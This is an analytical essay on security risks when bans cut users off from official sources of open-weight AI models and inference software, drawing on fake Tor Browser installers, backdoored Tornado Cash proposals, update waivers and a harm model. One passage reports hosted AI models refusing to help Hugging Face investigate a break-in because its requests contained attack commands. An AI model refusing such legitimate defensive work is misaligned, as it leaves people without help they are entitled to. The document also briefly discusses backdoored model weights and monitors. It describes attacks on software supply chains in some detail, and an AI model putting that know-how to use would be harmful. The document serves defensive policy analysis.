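People quickly replaced Runway's missing files, and many users apparently chose a replacement by its name and popularity. These uploads may all be good, and users still had Hugging Face's scan, which a hosting ban would remove. Each file in Comfy-Org's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* has the site's "Safe" label, but the label doesn't show that the file matches Runway's.

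### Two users after a ban

Suppose a hosting ban has removed Qwen from American hubs. A year later, the travel company and a small language school each lose their copy in a disk failure. Both find the same Qwen model on a file-sharing network, in safetensors format. Before the ban, the travel company saved Alibaba's list of hashes on a separate disk, but the school didn't.

The travel company downloads the model and computes the hashes. If a weights file doesn't match, the company deletes it and tries another source, losing only some time. Once all the files match, the company has what Alibaba released, no matter who supplied them, and is as safe from a tampered copy as it was before the ban.

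The school can compute the same hashes but has nothing to compare them with. It could look for a signature from Alibaba, an archived copy of the old hub page, or a research paper that printed the hashes. Failing that, it could ask several people who still have the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 10% chance of giving the school an attacker's hash. If three people answer independently, the chance that all three give an attacker's hash is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But if all three copied the hash from the same web page, the chance is still 10%. Matching answers are therefore much weaker evidence when people have copied one another, as ZXC172 copied Comfy-Org.

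The school's best option may be to ask the travel company for its list. The school would have to trust the company, but the company could send the list in one email and wouldn't have to send any weights, which the ban might forbid.

Suppose Alibaba has since retrained the model to fix a weakness that lets customers trick it into revealing other people's bookings. Their copies still match the old hashes, so neither user gets any sign that something is wrong. Both would have to learn about the new version from Alibaba's site or from someone who follows its releases, and then get a new hash they could trust.

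## What happened when other software lost its official source

No law seems to have removed a popular open-weight model from its official channels yet, so the best evidence about what would follow comes from other kinds of software.

### Tor Browser in China

The nonprofit Tor Project publishes Tor Browser, a free browser that hides who is visiting a website by sending the traffic through several volunteers' computers. China blocks the project's website, so people there often download the browser from elsewhere, according to *OnionPoison*, a report on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky.

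In January 2022, a popular Chinese-language YouTube channel about online anonymity posted a video with two download links for Tor Browser. One led to the official website, which viewers in China couldn't normally open, and the other led to an installer on a Chinese file-sharing service. The video was YouTube's top result for "Tor Browser" in Chinese and had more than 64,000 views.

The installer looked exactly like the real one but had no digital signature. It replaced one of the browser's libraries with a malicious one, which passed the browser's requests on to a copy of the original so the browser still worked. The malicious library also downloaded spyware that contacted the attackers every two minutes and could run any command they sent. They could use it to collect the victim's browsing history, WeChat and QQ account IDs, and the names of Wi-Fi networks the victim had connected to.

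The attackers also stopped the browser from updating by replacing an underscore with a dash in the address it uses to check for updates. Securelist suggests that they did this because an update would have overwritten the malicious library. Without updates, victims also missed every later security fix.

The Tor Project repaired this remotely, as its executive director, Isabela Fernandes, explained in CyberScoop's *‘Poisoned’ Tor Browser tracks Chinese users’ online history, location*. The altered address was still on the project's own domain, so the project redirected it to the real updates. Infected browsers could then update again, which probably removed the malicious library but couldn't bring back stolen data. The repair needed a publisher who was still working and free to help, and there might not be one after a ban on maintenance.

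All the victims Kaspersky detected were in China, and the attackers' server sent the spyware only to Chinese internet addresses. But Kaspersky doesn't say how many victims there were, and the number of views doesn't show how many people installed the browser. How much the block contributed is also unclear. China blocks YouTube too, so people who watched the video there probably already had a way around the censorship, and some of them might have been able to open the official link.

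### Tor Browser in Russia

Some Russian internet providers began blocking Tor on December 1, 2021. Russia had more than 300,000 daily Tor users, about 15% of the world total. On December 7, *Responding to Tor censorship in Russia* (ggus, 2021), a post on the Tor Project's blog, warned that attackers could offer fake copies if people couldn't reach the project's website. The government blocked the website just after the post appeared. According to *Russia blocks access to Tor browser website* (Global Voices, 2021), the official reason was that the site had published information about tools for reaching illegal content.

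Russians could still get the browser from the Tor Project through a mirror (a copy of its site at another address) or GetTor, a service for people who can't reach the site. Blocking of the Tor network itself was uneven. OONI's *[Report] Russia started blocking Tor* (2021), from a group that measures internet censorship, found signs of it on 15 of more than 65 Russian networks tested. But some people got the browser from unofficial sources, and Securelist's *Copy-paste heist or clipboard-injector attacks on cryptousers* describes what they received, probably through file-sharing networks or a download program.

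The fake installer was itself unsigned, but it contained the Tor Project's real installer, with its valid signature, and a password-protected archive of malware. It ran the real installer while unpacking the malware. Victims therefore had a genuine Tor Browser, and checking the browser itself would have shown nothing wrong.

When the victim copied a cryptocurrency wallet address, as people do to make a payment, the malware replaced it with one of the thief's addresses. It didn't need to contact a server, so it could stay unnoticed for years.

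Between January 2022 and February 2023, Kaspersky recorded roughly 16,000 detections of clipper malware spread through fake copies of Tor Browser, in at least 52 countries but mostly in Russia and Eastern Europe. Kaspersky's press release, *New clipper malware steals US$400,000 in cryptocurrencies via fake Tor Browser* (2023), gives a figure of more than 15,000 but describes it as users in one place and attacks in another, so the number of people affected is uncertain.

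The release estimates that victims lost at least $400,000. The researchers took the thief's wallet addresses from hundreds of malware samples and added up what those wallets had received. The total could be too high because they assumed that all the money came from victims, or too low because they couldn't see payments in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides amounts, and saw only some of the infections.

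Securelist infers a connection between the campaign and the ban on the Tor Project's website. The timing gives this some support, since the first fake installers appeared in December 2021, but the larger wave came only in August 2022. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and blocked many other websites, which gave people new reasons to want Tor. The malware also reached users in the United States and Germany, where the official site was available.

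Criminals were already promoting a fake Russian-language Tor Browser in 2017, before the ban, according to WeLiveSecurity (2019), a site run by the security company ESET. One of their websites showed every visitor a warning that their browser was out of date, even if it wasn't. The fake browser was based on a version from January 2018 and had updates turned off, so someone still using it in October 2019 was missing 21 months of fixes. It altered payments on three Russian-language darknet markets, and the criminals' wallets had received more than $40,000 in bitcoin.

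The 2021 ban didn't create this kind of crime, though it may have made it more common. Testing that would require counting fake installers the same way before and after the ban. The criminals active before the ban advertised their version as a way around Russian censorship, so blocks on other websites may have helped them find victims.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, a service that pools many people's deposits to hide where each withdrawal came from. A depositor gets a secret code called a deposit note, and anyone who has the note can withdraw the money. The US government sanctioned the service in 2022 and charged its developers with money laundering and sanctions violations. According to Risky Biz News' *Backdoor code found in Tornado Cash* (2024), officials said the service had helped launder more than $1 billion, including hundreds of millions for North Korean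 hackers.

The original website disappeared after the sanctions, but the code remained public. The crypto critic Molly White noted in 2023 that people still used the mixer fairly often. Many reached it through IPFS, a network whose members store and share copies of files.

Holders of a token called TORN vote on changes to Tornado Cash. In May 2023, an attacker submitted a proposal and claimed it worked the same way as an earlier one. But the attacker had added a function that allowed the proposal's code to be replaced, according to the security company Neodyme. After the vote, the attacker used this hidden function to gain 1.2 million votes and complete control of the voting system, The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reports.

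The attacker stole 483,000 TORN and exchanged most of them for about $890,000 in another cryptocurrency. The attacker then proposed returning control to the voters, who approved this on May 26. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that the takeover didn't affect the mixer itself, although it could have. The takeover harmed TORN holders instead. Some lost tokens they had locked up to vote, and the token's price fell by half before partly recovering, as Fortune reported.

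In the next attack, one of the project's developers hid malicious code for the mixer's user interface in a governance proposal. From January 1, 2024, the code sent copies of users' deposit notes to a private server, disguised as routine requests. Checkmarx's *Tornado Cash Theft Uncovered* says the attack affected people who used the service through IPFS gateways, which are websites that fetch files from IPFS for visitors. According to SoS-VO's *Malicious Code in Tornado Cash Governance Proposal Puts User Funds at Risk*, the leak lasted nearly two months, until a researcher called Gas404 discovered it. Nobody knows how much money the attacker took.

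The project's voting system probably explains most of the 2023 takeover. In October 2023, another attacker used a similar backdoored proposal against Synthetify, an inactive project that was not under sanctions. Ronghui Gu, a cofounder of the auditing company CertiK, told Fortune that outside experts should check every proposal, but that this wasn't standard practice. Such checks are slow and expensive. The sanctions may have made the takeover easier by driving away people who would otherwise have read the proposals, but nobody seems to have measured this.

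The sanctions are more clearly connected to the leak, because they left people without the original website. But the attacker was one of the project's own developers and might have been able to put the same code on an official website.

Both attacks came through changes that the voters had approved. Someone who kept using a copy of the interface from December 2023 would have avoided the leak. A fork of vLLM that publishes patches quickly without careful review could have the same problem, and its users might be worse off than people with a frozen copy.

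### VeraCrypt and yt-dlp

Some software has lost its official source without much apparent harm to users. In May 2014, the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free program for encrypting disks, stopped working on it and warned that it might contain unfixed security problems. Many users moved to VeraCrypt, a fork that the programmer Mounir Idrassi had started the year before.

In 2015, a Google researcher found two serious flaws in TrueCrypt's Windows code. VeraCrypt had inherited both, and Idrassi fixed them there, but TrueCrypt had no maintainers left to fix them. People who switched to VeraCrypt were therefore safer than people who kept the last official version of TrueCrypt. An outside audit of VeraCrypt in 2016 found other serious flaws, most of which Idrassi soon fixed.

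youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, lost its official page on the code-hosting site GitHub in October 2020, after a complaint from the American recording industry. GitHub restored the page a few weeks later. Many users have since moved to a fork called yt-dlp, mainly because its developers add features and fix problems faster. This is weaker evidence about bans, since the official source was missing only briefly and users had other reasons to switch.

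The forks VeraCrypt and yt-dlp could both publish openly on ordinary websites, so users could easily find them and report problems. VeraCrypt's maintainer also used his real name, and outsiders were willing to audit his work. yt-dlp's main developers use pseudonyms, but anyone can read the record of their changes. Tornado Cash's code was public too, but sanctions make it legally risky for a reputable company to host or audit a project.

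These two forks are well known partly because they succeeded. Forks that failed or harmed their users may have attracted less attention, so two good outcomes don't show how often forks succeed.

### Unofficial Android apps

Android users get most of their apps from Google Play, the official store, but can also use other stores or install files themselves. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) compared these sources using records collected from June to September 2019 from 12 million phones with a security company's antivirus program. It classed an app file as unwanted if at least four antivirus programs flagged it. This definition covers malware and less harmful software, such as apps that show abusive advertising.

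| Source | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of the source's app files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Mostly files that users opened by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

By the last column, other stores were about five times as risky as Google Play, but that column counts each file once, no matter how many people installed it. The risk per install, calculated from the first two columns, was about 2.4 times Google Play's for other stores and roughly 19 times for files that users mostly opened by hand. Kotzias and colleagues point out that some of those users may have wanted the flagged apps, for example because an app did something useful that the official store doesn't allow.

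The share of unwanted files also differed greatly among the other stores. It was 0.7% in Amazon's store and 11.7% in Huawei's. Differences between countries can't explain all of this, because two Iranian stores, Bazaar and MyKet, had shares of 10.5% and 4.4%. How carefully a store checks its apps probably matters, although the stores may also attract different users and developers.

The study has other limitations. Phones without antivirus software may have more unwanted apps, and some large countries, including China and Indonesia, were underrepresented. The researchers had antivirus results for only 13% of the files and counted the rest as clean, so the true shares of unwanted apps are probably higher. They also couldn't tell where users got the files they opened by hand. The study compared sources while the official one was still available, so it doesn't show what happens when users lose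 it.

Google reports much larger differences. Google (2025) said it had found over 50 times more malware from apps downloaded from the internet than from apps on Google Play, and its *Android developer verification* gives a figure of over 90 times. The company doesn't explain how it calculated either number, and it used both to defend a new rule that app developers must verify their identities. Both figures cover only malware, while Kotzias and colleagues included milder kinds of unwanted software.

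### Piracy sites

People who use unofficial sources may take more risks in general, which would make those sources look more dangerous than they are. Telang (2018), in *Does Online Piracy make Computers Insecure?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each person with themselves. He used data from 253 people in Pittsburgh who let researchers monitor their Windows computers during 2016. Of these, 174 visited sites offering pirated material.

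His main model is

malwareᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β₁ log(total timeᵢₜ) + β₂ log(piracy timeᵢₜ) + controlsᵢₜ + εᵢₜ,

where malwareᵢₜ is the number of new malware files on person i's computer in month t. The term αᵢ captures what stays the same about a person, such as a general taste for risk, and δₜ captures what affects everyone in a given month. The controls include time spent on gambling, gaming and adult sites, and εᵢₜ is the remaining error. β₂ shows whether a person picks up more malware in months when they spend more time on piracy sites.

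Telang estimates β₂ at 0.054 and concludes that doubling the time spent on piracy sites raises the number of malware files by about 20%. This seems slightly too high. If the logarithm is natural, as his variable names suggest, doubling the time adds 0.054 × ln 2, or about 0.037 files a month. The average was 0.24 files, so the increase is about 16%. His other model, designed for counts, gives about 14% under the same assumption.

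The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.027, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. When Telang leaves out adware, the main model's result is no longer significant at the 5% level, although the effect is still clear in the count model.

Comparing people with themselves doesn't remove every confounder. Someone who looks for a free film one month may also download a cracked game that month, and the game could carry the malware. Telang also didn't record what people did on the piracy sites, so the malware may have come from advertisements instead of the pirated files. He found no sign that heavier users of piracy sites were more likely to install antivirus software.

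Telang's result is much smaller than that of an industry study he cites, which reported that people were 28 times more likely to get malware from piracy sites. That study examined 800 sites but didn't observe any users. Real people may avoid the worst sites or ignore suspicious links, so their actual risk may be lower.

### Similarities to machine learning software

Tor Browser resembles an inference server such as Ollama more than it resembles a model, because people look for both programs by name and both need regular updates. If a ban removed Ollama from its official channels, attackers could post a fake installer under a helpful video and turn off the program's updates, as they did with Tor Browser in China.

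Safetensors weights couldn't carry the spyware themselves, but an attacker could copy the Russian method by putting genuine Qwen weights in a folder with a malicious installer. The weights would match the travel company's saved hashes, but that check wouldn't detect the installer, so the company should use only the files on Alibaba's list.

The Chinese and Russian governments blocked the Tor Project's website, but the Tor Project kept working abroad, as Alibaba could under an American hosting ban. The United States doesn't usually block foreign websites, so an American could probably reach Alibaba's site more easily than someone in China can reach the Tor Project's. The harm may therefore be smaller than in the Tor cases for a foreign model, but it could be larger for an American one, because its publisher would also have to stop work.

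The Tornado Cash case is closer to a ban on maintenance, since the law made working on the software risky. But a stolen deposit note gives a thief money immediately, which makes a mixer like Tornado Cash an unusually attractive target. An attacker who slipped malicious code into a fork of PyTorch would usually have to do more to profit, such as find credentials on the victims' machines.

One programmer could do much of the work on VeraCrypt, but PyTorch is far larger and needs regular changes to work with new hardware. A fork would need many skilled people, and probably a company to pay them. A foreign company that depended on PyTorch, such as Alibaba, would have good reason to fund one. It might check its releases as carefully as Amazon checks its apps, so its users could be much safer than people downloading from strangers.

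If unofficial sites were about five times as bad as Hugging Face, as the Android study might suggest, the rates of malicious models in the large scans would rise from one in 8,000 and one in 900 to about one in 1,600 and one in 180. Both are lower than the one in 100 assumed earlier, but the factor of five comes from phone apps, many of which were only unwanted, and it could be quite wrong for models.

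## How earlier bans treated security updates

A law can prevent some of this harm by making an exception for security fixes. American regulators have made such exceptions for phones, drones and home routers. The router ban was a security measure, but without an exception it would have stopped the routers' security patches.

### The router ban

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to approve most radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States. On March 23, 2026, it added consumer routers produced in any foreign country to its Covered List, which bars new models from approval. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026), nearly all consumer routers come from abroad. People could keep their routers, and shops could keep selling models the FCC had already approved.

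The FCC acted on a finding by a group of national security officials. As the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026), the officials linked foreign routers to Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon, three hacking campaigns against American infrastructure.

The threat to updates came from an older rule. The FCC treats a software update as a modification of approved equipment, but normally allows minor modifications, or "permissive changes", without a new approval. In October 2025 it withdrew this permission for equipment on the Covered List, which then mostly covered equipment from particular companies, such as Huawei. Five months later the list included almost every home router, so the rule also prevented their makers from patching them.

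The FCC waived the rule against updates for routers on the day it listed them. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) explains that "safety and security features regarding the continued operation of routers support a limited waiver". The waiver allowed updates that reduce harm to consumers, including security patches and changes that keep a router compatible with other systems, until at least March 1, 2027. The FCC listed foreign drones on December 22, 2025, but didn't waive the rule for them until January 21, so their makers apparently couldn't legally update them for about a month.

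Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that blocking security updates "seemingly would be contrary to the purposes" of the listing. But they thought the 2027 deadline might press router makers to move production to the United States, since a maker with a plan to do so could apply for an exemption. If the makers didn't move, their routers' owners would bear the security risk.

On May 8, after a letter from the Consumer Technology Association (Smalley, *FCC pushes ban on security updates for foreign-made routers, drones to 2029*), the FCC soon removed most of that pressure by extending both waivers to at least January 1, 2029. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) also widened them. The first waivers covered only Class I changes, which don't make a device perform worse than it did when the FCC approved it. The new one added Class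 II changes, which can worsen performance as long as the device still meets the minimum standards and the maker submits test results. This matters because a security fix can slow a device down. Other modifications remained prohibited without an exemption, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

In July, the FCC proposed making the exception permanent for all covered equipment it had already approved. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) would allow security patches, updates needed to keep existing functions working, and updates for compatibility with supported operating systems. Congress has forbidden the agency to approve covered equipment and put no exception for updates in the statute, so the FCC argues that minor updates are not applications for approval.

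On July 28, the FCC listed foreign power inverters and advanced robots and issued a waiver covering both classes of change until at least 2029. An update exception had already become a routine part of adding a whole category of equipment to the list.

Router owners never lost legal access to patches, so this case can't show how much harm a freeze would have done, and the FCC didn't estimate that harm in its notices. The notices do show that the FCC, despite having strong security reasons for a ban, still judged that old devices needed patches.

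### Huawei, Kaspersky and TikTok

In May 2019, the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List, which it later considered using against Chinese AI laboratories. American companies then needed a licence to supply Huawei with their technology. Google, for example, therefore couldn't freely supply updates for its software on Huawei's phones.

Four days later, the department restored some of this trade for 90 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed software updates for Huawei phones that were on public sale by May 16, 2019, and for networks under contracts signed by that date. It also let people tell Huawei about security flaws in its products. Before using the licence, a supplier had to certify in writing that the transaction qualified and keep the statement on file.

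The department extended the licence several times, first to November 2019 and finally to August 13, 2020, then let most of it lapse. *Commerce Tightens Huawei Restrictions, Aims to Close Loopholes* quotes the department's explanation that the aim was "to allow time for companies and persons to shift to other sources". Thompson Hine's *Commerce Confirms Expiration of Temporary General License for Huawei Transactions* (2020) reports that one part became permanent, so people may still do security research on existing Huawei equipment and disclose flaws to the company.

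Owners of Huawei phones had almost 15 months of protected support. Huawei could still write its own updates afterwards because the rules restricted its suppliers, but owners could miss fixes for parts from American companies.

Commerce was stricter with Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company whose researchers studied the fake Tor Browsers. The department's June 2024 determination banned new sales from July 20 and all updates from September 29, giving customers a little over three months to switch. Antivirus programs have deep access to a computer, and the department saw updates as part of the danger because it feared that Russia could make Kaspersky install malicious software or withhold updates.

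Americans could legally keep Kaspersky's antivirus program, but without updates it would recognise less and less new malware. In September, Kaspersky moved many American customers to UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Some complained that it was installed without their agreement. They were probably safer with a maintained program than with an abandoned one, but the switch also shows how much power whoever controls a program's updates has over its users' computers.

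The 2024 law on TikTok has no exception for security fixes. It bars app stores and hosting companies from helping to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sells it. The penalty can reach $5,000 for each user affected. When the ban took effect in January 2025, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores, so copies already on phones could no longer get updates from them. President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, but the two companies restored the app only on February 13, after the attorney general had given them written assurances. The gap was probably too short to reveal much about security, but it shows that an order not to enforce a ban may not be enough to restore updates.

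### Designing an exception for AI software

An exception for security updates matters most in a law that forbids maintaining frameworks and inference servers. If a law banned only the hosting of Qwen, legislators would mainly need to say that keeping the code that runs Qwen is legal.

The router waiver and the Huawei licence both used a cutoff date, covering product models that were already approved or on sale. Legislators could do the same for software by covering every version released before the ban, but maintainers can't realistically patch them all. By the lower estimate, vLLM has about 15 serious flaws a year, so supporting one version would take about 15 fixes a year, and supporting ten could take up to 150. It would be less work to support only the last version before the ban and let everyone upgrade to it. Some users would also have to change other software, and for a few, the last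 version would no longer run their model.

The exception should probably cover versions rather than particular copies. If it protected only copies downloaded before the ban, somebody would have to register them, and people with unregistered copies would go without patches.

The FCC's proposed categories are a reasonable start for deciding which changes count as security updates. They rightly include compatibility changes, since without them a server may be stuck with an old version of PyTorch. Support for new processors is more doubtful, since it could let people run the banned software much faster.

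How strict this rule should be depends on the purpose of the ban. If legislators want to slow AI development everywhere, faster software undermines that goal, whoever writes it. If they distrust a particular Chinese developer, they care mainly about who sends the update and little about speed.

A ban could let the original maintainers keep publishing patches, since they know the code best and usually aren't its target. A law against Qwen, for example, could allow patches from vLLM's maintainers while blocking new weights from Alibaba. The FCC is considering a similar distinction. It has asked whether permanent permission should cover only equipment listed because of where it was made, and not equipment from companies the government has named as threats.

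Approval before release is the safest way to stop a forbidden change, but it leaves users waiting. If officials took two months to approve each patch while the flaws were already public, vLLM users would be waiting for two or three serious fixes at any time. Under the FCC's ordinary rules, a Class I change generally needs no filing and a Class II change needs test results. Since July, a company named on the list must seek full certification for any change. The drone maker DJI had objected that a blanket ban on changes would make its products and American airspace less safe. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute, wanted full recertification to prevent tampering.

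For open source software, maintainers could publish a change first and certify in writing that it qualifies, as Huawei's suppliers did. Auditors could then examine the changed lines, which are public, and order the removal of anything that breaks the rules. Some forbidden improvements would be available for a while. The law could require prior approval for new weights, because nobody can tell what they do by reading them.

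The FCC set the first deadline for router updates at March 1, 2027. It called the date "convenient" because it matched an exemption from another department, though Wiley Rein's lawyers couldn't find that exemption in the published listing. The date had little to do with how long people keep routers. Huawei's users depended on a series of short extensions, which must have made planning difficult.

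An AI exception could instead last until few copies remain, as estimated from patch downloads. A fixed end date some years away would be simpler and would give users a reason to switch. In either case, permission to report flaws should be permanent, as it is for Huawei, because users may need to know about a flaw even when nobody will fix it.

### A loader fix and a faster release

Suppose legislators ban further work on inference servers but make an exception for security updates. A researcher then finds that one server's model loader, which reads model files, doesn't check the length a file gives for a block of weights, so a malicious file can corrupt the server's memory.

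The maintainers fix this with twelve lines of code that check the length. They also have a release nearly ready that contains the same twelve lines and a faster way of generating text. With it, ten machines can do the work of thirteen. If the ban is meant to limit AI capabilities, the exception should cover the fix but not the release. An auditor might sort the changes like this:

| Change in the release | Allowed? | Reason |
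|---|---|---|
| Check the length of each block | Yes | It blocks the attack and adds no new function |
| Add an automatic test for the flaw | Yes | It stops a later patch from bringing the flaw back, though attackers can read it too |
| Generate text 30% faster | No | Users get more from the same machines |
| Work with a newer, patched PyTorch | Yes | Users can stop running a vulnerable framework |
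| Run a new family of models | No | The old models don't need it |

The maintainers can backport the fix, which means applying the twelve lines to the last permitted version and publishing only that. This takes extra work because they have to test the fix on older code. If they had already rewritten the loader, they might have to rewrite the fix too.

Some security fixes also improve speed. For example, replacing pickle with safetensors removes a way to run malicious code and can make models load faster. A rule against every improvement would block this fix. The FCC has faced a similar problem with hardware. It now lets makers replace some scarce router parts, but they can't use the replacements to "improve performance or capability", according to Mondaq's *FCC Allows Limited Hardware Changes to Covered List Routers*.

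A regulator could let patches make text generation slightly faster, say by up to 2% in total, but it would have to compare every patch with the last version before the ban. If it compared each monthly patch with the previous version instead, the software could be 1.02¹², or about 1.27, times as fast after a year, nearly the improvement that the auditor refused above.

### Objections to an exception

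Patches make banned software more useful, so fewer people will give it up. The Commerce Department's Kaspersky ban relied partly on the loss of updates to make people stop using the software, since an antivirus program without updates is soon not worth keeping. An exception for security updates could therefore protect each remaining user but also lead more people to keep using the software.

Allowing security patches for banned software could reduce or increase break-ins. In an invented example, a thousand companies run a banned server, and 300 would keep it without patches, compared with 600 if patches were allowed. If attackers break into 2% of patched servers each year, allowing patches results in 12 break-ins a year. Ending patches would result in 30 if attackers break into 10% of unpatched servers, but only 9 if they break into 3%. In both cases, allowing patches leaves 300 more companies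 using software that the law was supposed to remove, which matters more if the software endangers other people as well as its owner.

An end date reduces this problem because companies that know patches will stop in two years have a reason to start replacing the server. It works less well if the ban covers every comparable product, so that companies have nothing to switch to.

Developers who oppose a ban could also present improvements as security fixes, since almost any rewrite of old code can plausibly be described as making it safer. The checks described above would catch a sudden jump in speed, but they only test text generation, so an auditor might miss a change that makes it easier to train new models. The law could allow changes to training code only when the flaw is in that code, and require the smallest change that fixes the flaw, though auditors would still have to make some difficult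 judgments.

Even a generous exception helps only if maintainers are willing to rely on it. Apple and Google have large legal departments, yet they kept TikTok out of their app stores for almost four weeks after the president had said he wouldn't enforce the law. A volunteer who fixes vLLM has much less reason to risk a fine. The router waivers also give less protection than they appear to, because the agency that granted them can decline to renew them. Maintainers would be safer if the statute itself included an exception for anyone who honestly tried to comply, including people who reported flaws or hosted patches.

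### A public body as publisher

If maintainers still refused, a public body such as a national cybersecurity agency could publish the patches itself. It could keep the last permitted version of each major framework and server, hire programmers to fix it, and sign the results with its own key. It could also post hashes of the official model files, so that the language school that lost its copy of Qwen could check a replacement without the agency hosting any weights. If the agency used The Update Framework, users would also notice any attempt to hide newer patches from them.

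This would be expensive for software as large as PyTorch, and the agency would compete with AI companies for programmers. It could instead pay the existing maintainers, which would also give them legal cover.

Some people wouldn't trust a government that banned their software and then offered to update it. An anonymous reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026) wondered whether the FCC had extended the waivers in return for backdoors in the updates. The reader gave no evidence, but people who kept a model illegally would have better reasons for suspicion. An agency issuing updates could publish the source code and make its builds reproducible so that outsiders could check them. It could also let universities distribute the updates so that users didn't have to leave a record on a government website.

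Neither the agency nor the maintainers could repair trojaned weights as a programmer could repair a loader with twelve missing lines, because nobody can identify and correct the few numbers that make a model upload passwords in January 2026. Retraining may not remove the backdoor, and a model changed enough to remove it may count as a new model under the ban.

The agency's hashes would reveal a copy that a third party had altered, but not a backdoor that the original publisher had planted. The agency should therefore say that a hash shows where a file came from, not that the file is safe. If it found a backdoor in an official model, it could warn users and publish a monitor that blocks suspicious commands, but the best advice for most users would be to delete the model.

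## How large the harm could be and who would bear it

Whether a maintenance exception or a public publisher is worthwhile depends on how much harm a ban would do without one. A ban can make the software more dangerous for everyone who keeps using it and still reduce total harm if enough people stop.

### When total harm rises

Let N be the number of users before the ban and s the share who continue afterwards. Someone who uses official copies has a yearly chance pₒ of suffering a compromise, such as a break-in or an infection from a malicious file. For someone who relies on unofficial or unpatched copies, the chance is pᵤ. If each compromise costs the user L on average, yearly harm is N·L·pₒ before the ban and N·L·s·pᵤ after it. The change is

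N·L·(s·pᵤ − pₒ),

so total harm rises only if pᵤ/pₒ is greater than 1/s. If 10% of users continue, their copies have to be more than ten times as dangerous as official ones before the total goes up. If half continue, anything above twice as dangerous is enough.

As an illustration, take a risk ratio of 5, which is about what the Android study found for other app stores compared with Google Play. The other starting values in this table are invented:

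| | Before the ban | 10% continue | 50% continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Yearly chance of compromise | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Compromises a year | 1,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Total loss at $10,000 each | $10 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| Average loss per user | $100 | $500 | $500 |

If each remaining user suffers five times as much harm after the ban, total harm halves when 10% of users continue and rises to two and a half times its old level when 50% do. It stays the same when 20% continue.

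The ratio also depends on the kind of ban. Under a hosting ban, a company that keeps its official copy of Qwen and keeps patching vLLM is about as safe as before. Suppose only one in ten continuing users gets a new copy from a stranger in a given year and faces five times the risk as a result. The average ratio is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, and total harm rises only if more than 71% of users (1/1.4) continue using the software.

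A ban on maintenance could produce a much higher ratio. The vLLM copy frozen for a year had at least eight known serious flaws, about 13 times as many as a copy patched after two weeks. But attackers never use most flaws, and they also get into patched servers with stolen passwords, so the ratio of actual compromises is probably well below 13.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats everyone who stops as perfectly safe. Most of them will switch to another tool, which attackers can also compromise. If the yearly chance with the replacement is pₐ, the change in harm becomes

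N·L·(s·pᵤ + (1 − s)·pₐ − pₒ).

If the replacement is as risky as the old software, total harm rises whenever unofficial copies are riskier than the official ones were. For example, if 10% of users continue with unofficial copies that are five times as risky, total harm rises by 40%. It would fall by 5% if the replacement were half as risky as the old software, and by half if the replacement carried no risk. The safety of the replacement can therefore matter as much as the number of people who disobey the ban.

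Many people would probably switch to a model that a company runs. The company would patch the software, which removes the danger of an old inference server, but customers would need accounts and keys that attackers can steal. In October 2026, intruders took OpenAI and Anthropic access keys that developers had stored with OpenCode, a programming assistant, and some developers were billed for requests they hadn't made, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*.

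Others would look for something free. Help Net Security's *Fake Claude Opus 5 app delivers malware and wipes its own tracks* (2026) describes a GitHub page that offered a free desktop version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The download stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and only one of 66 antivirus engines flagged it when researchers checked.

People who stop using the banned software may also lose a tool they need. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, the hosted models it tried first refused to help because its requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. A company without such a model might take longer to recover from an attack, which would raise L.

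Both s and pᵤ also change over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the users continue in the first year after a ban and that half of those remaining stop in each later year. Suppose also that the risk ratio is 2 in the first year and rises by 3 each year as flaws accumulate. Yearly harm over four years would then be 100%, 125%, 100% and 69% of its level before the ban, and the four-year total would be almost the same as without a ban. Measuring the harm only at six months, or only in the fourth year, would therefore give the wrong impression.

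### How many people would continue

Nobody seems to know N for any model family. Alibaba says people downloaded its models more than 3 billion times in six months, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*. Hugging Face's figures for 2026, published in August, were 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

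Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Even if all of them used Qwen, its 3 billion downloads would average about 170 per user. But people can download most models there without an account, so Qwen could have more than 18 million users.

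Business use is substantial. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that half of the Fortune 500 have private or open models on Hugging Face. In June 2026, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests on Vercel, a platform for running web applications.

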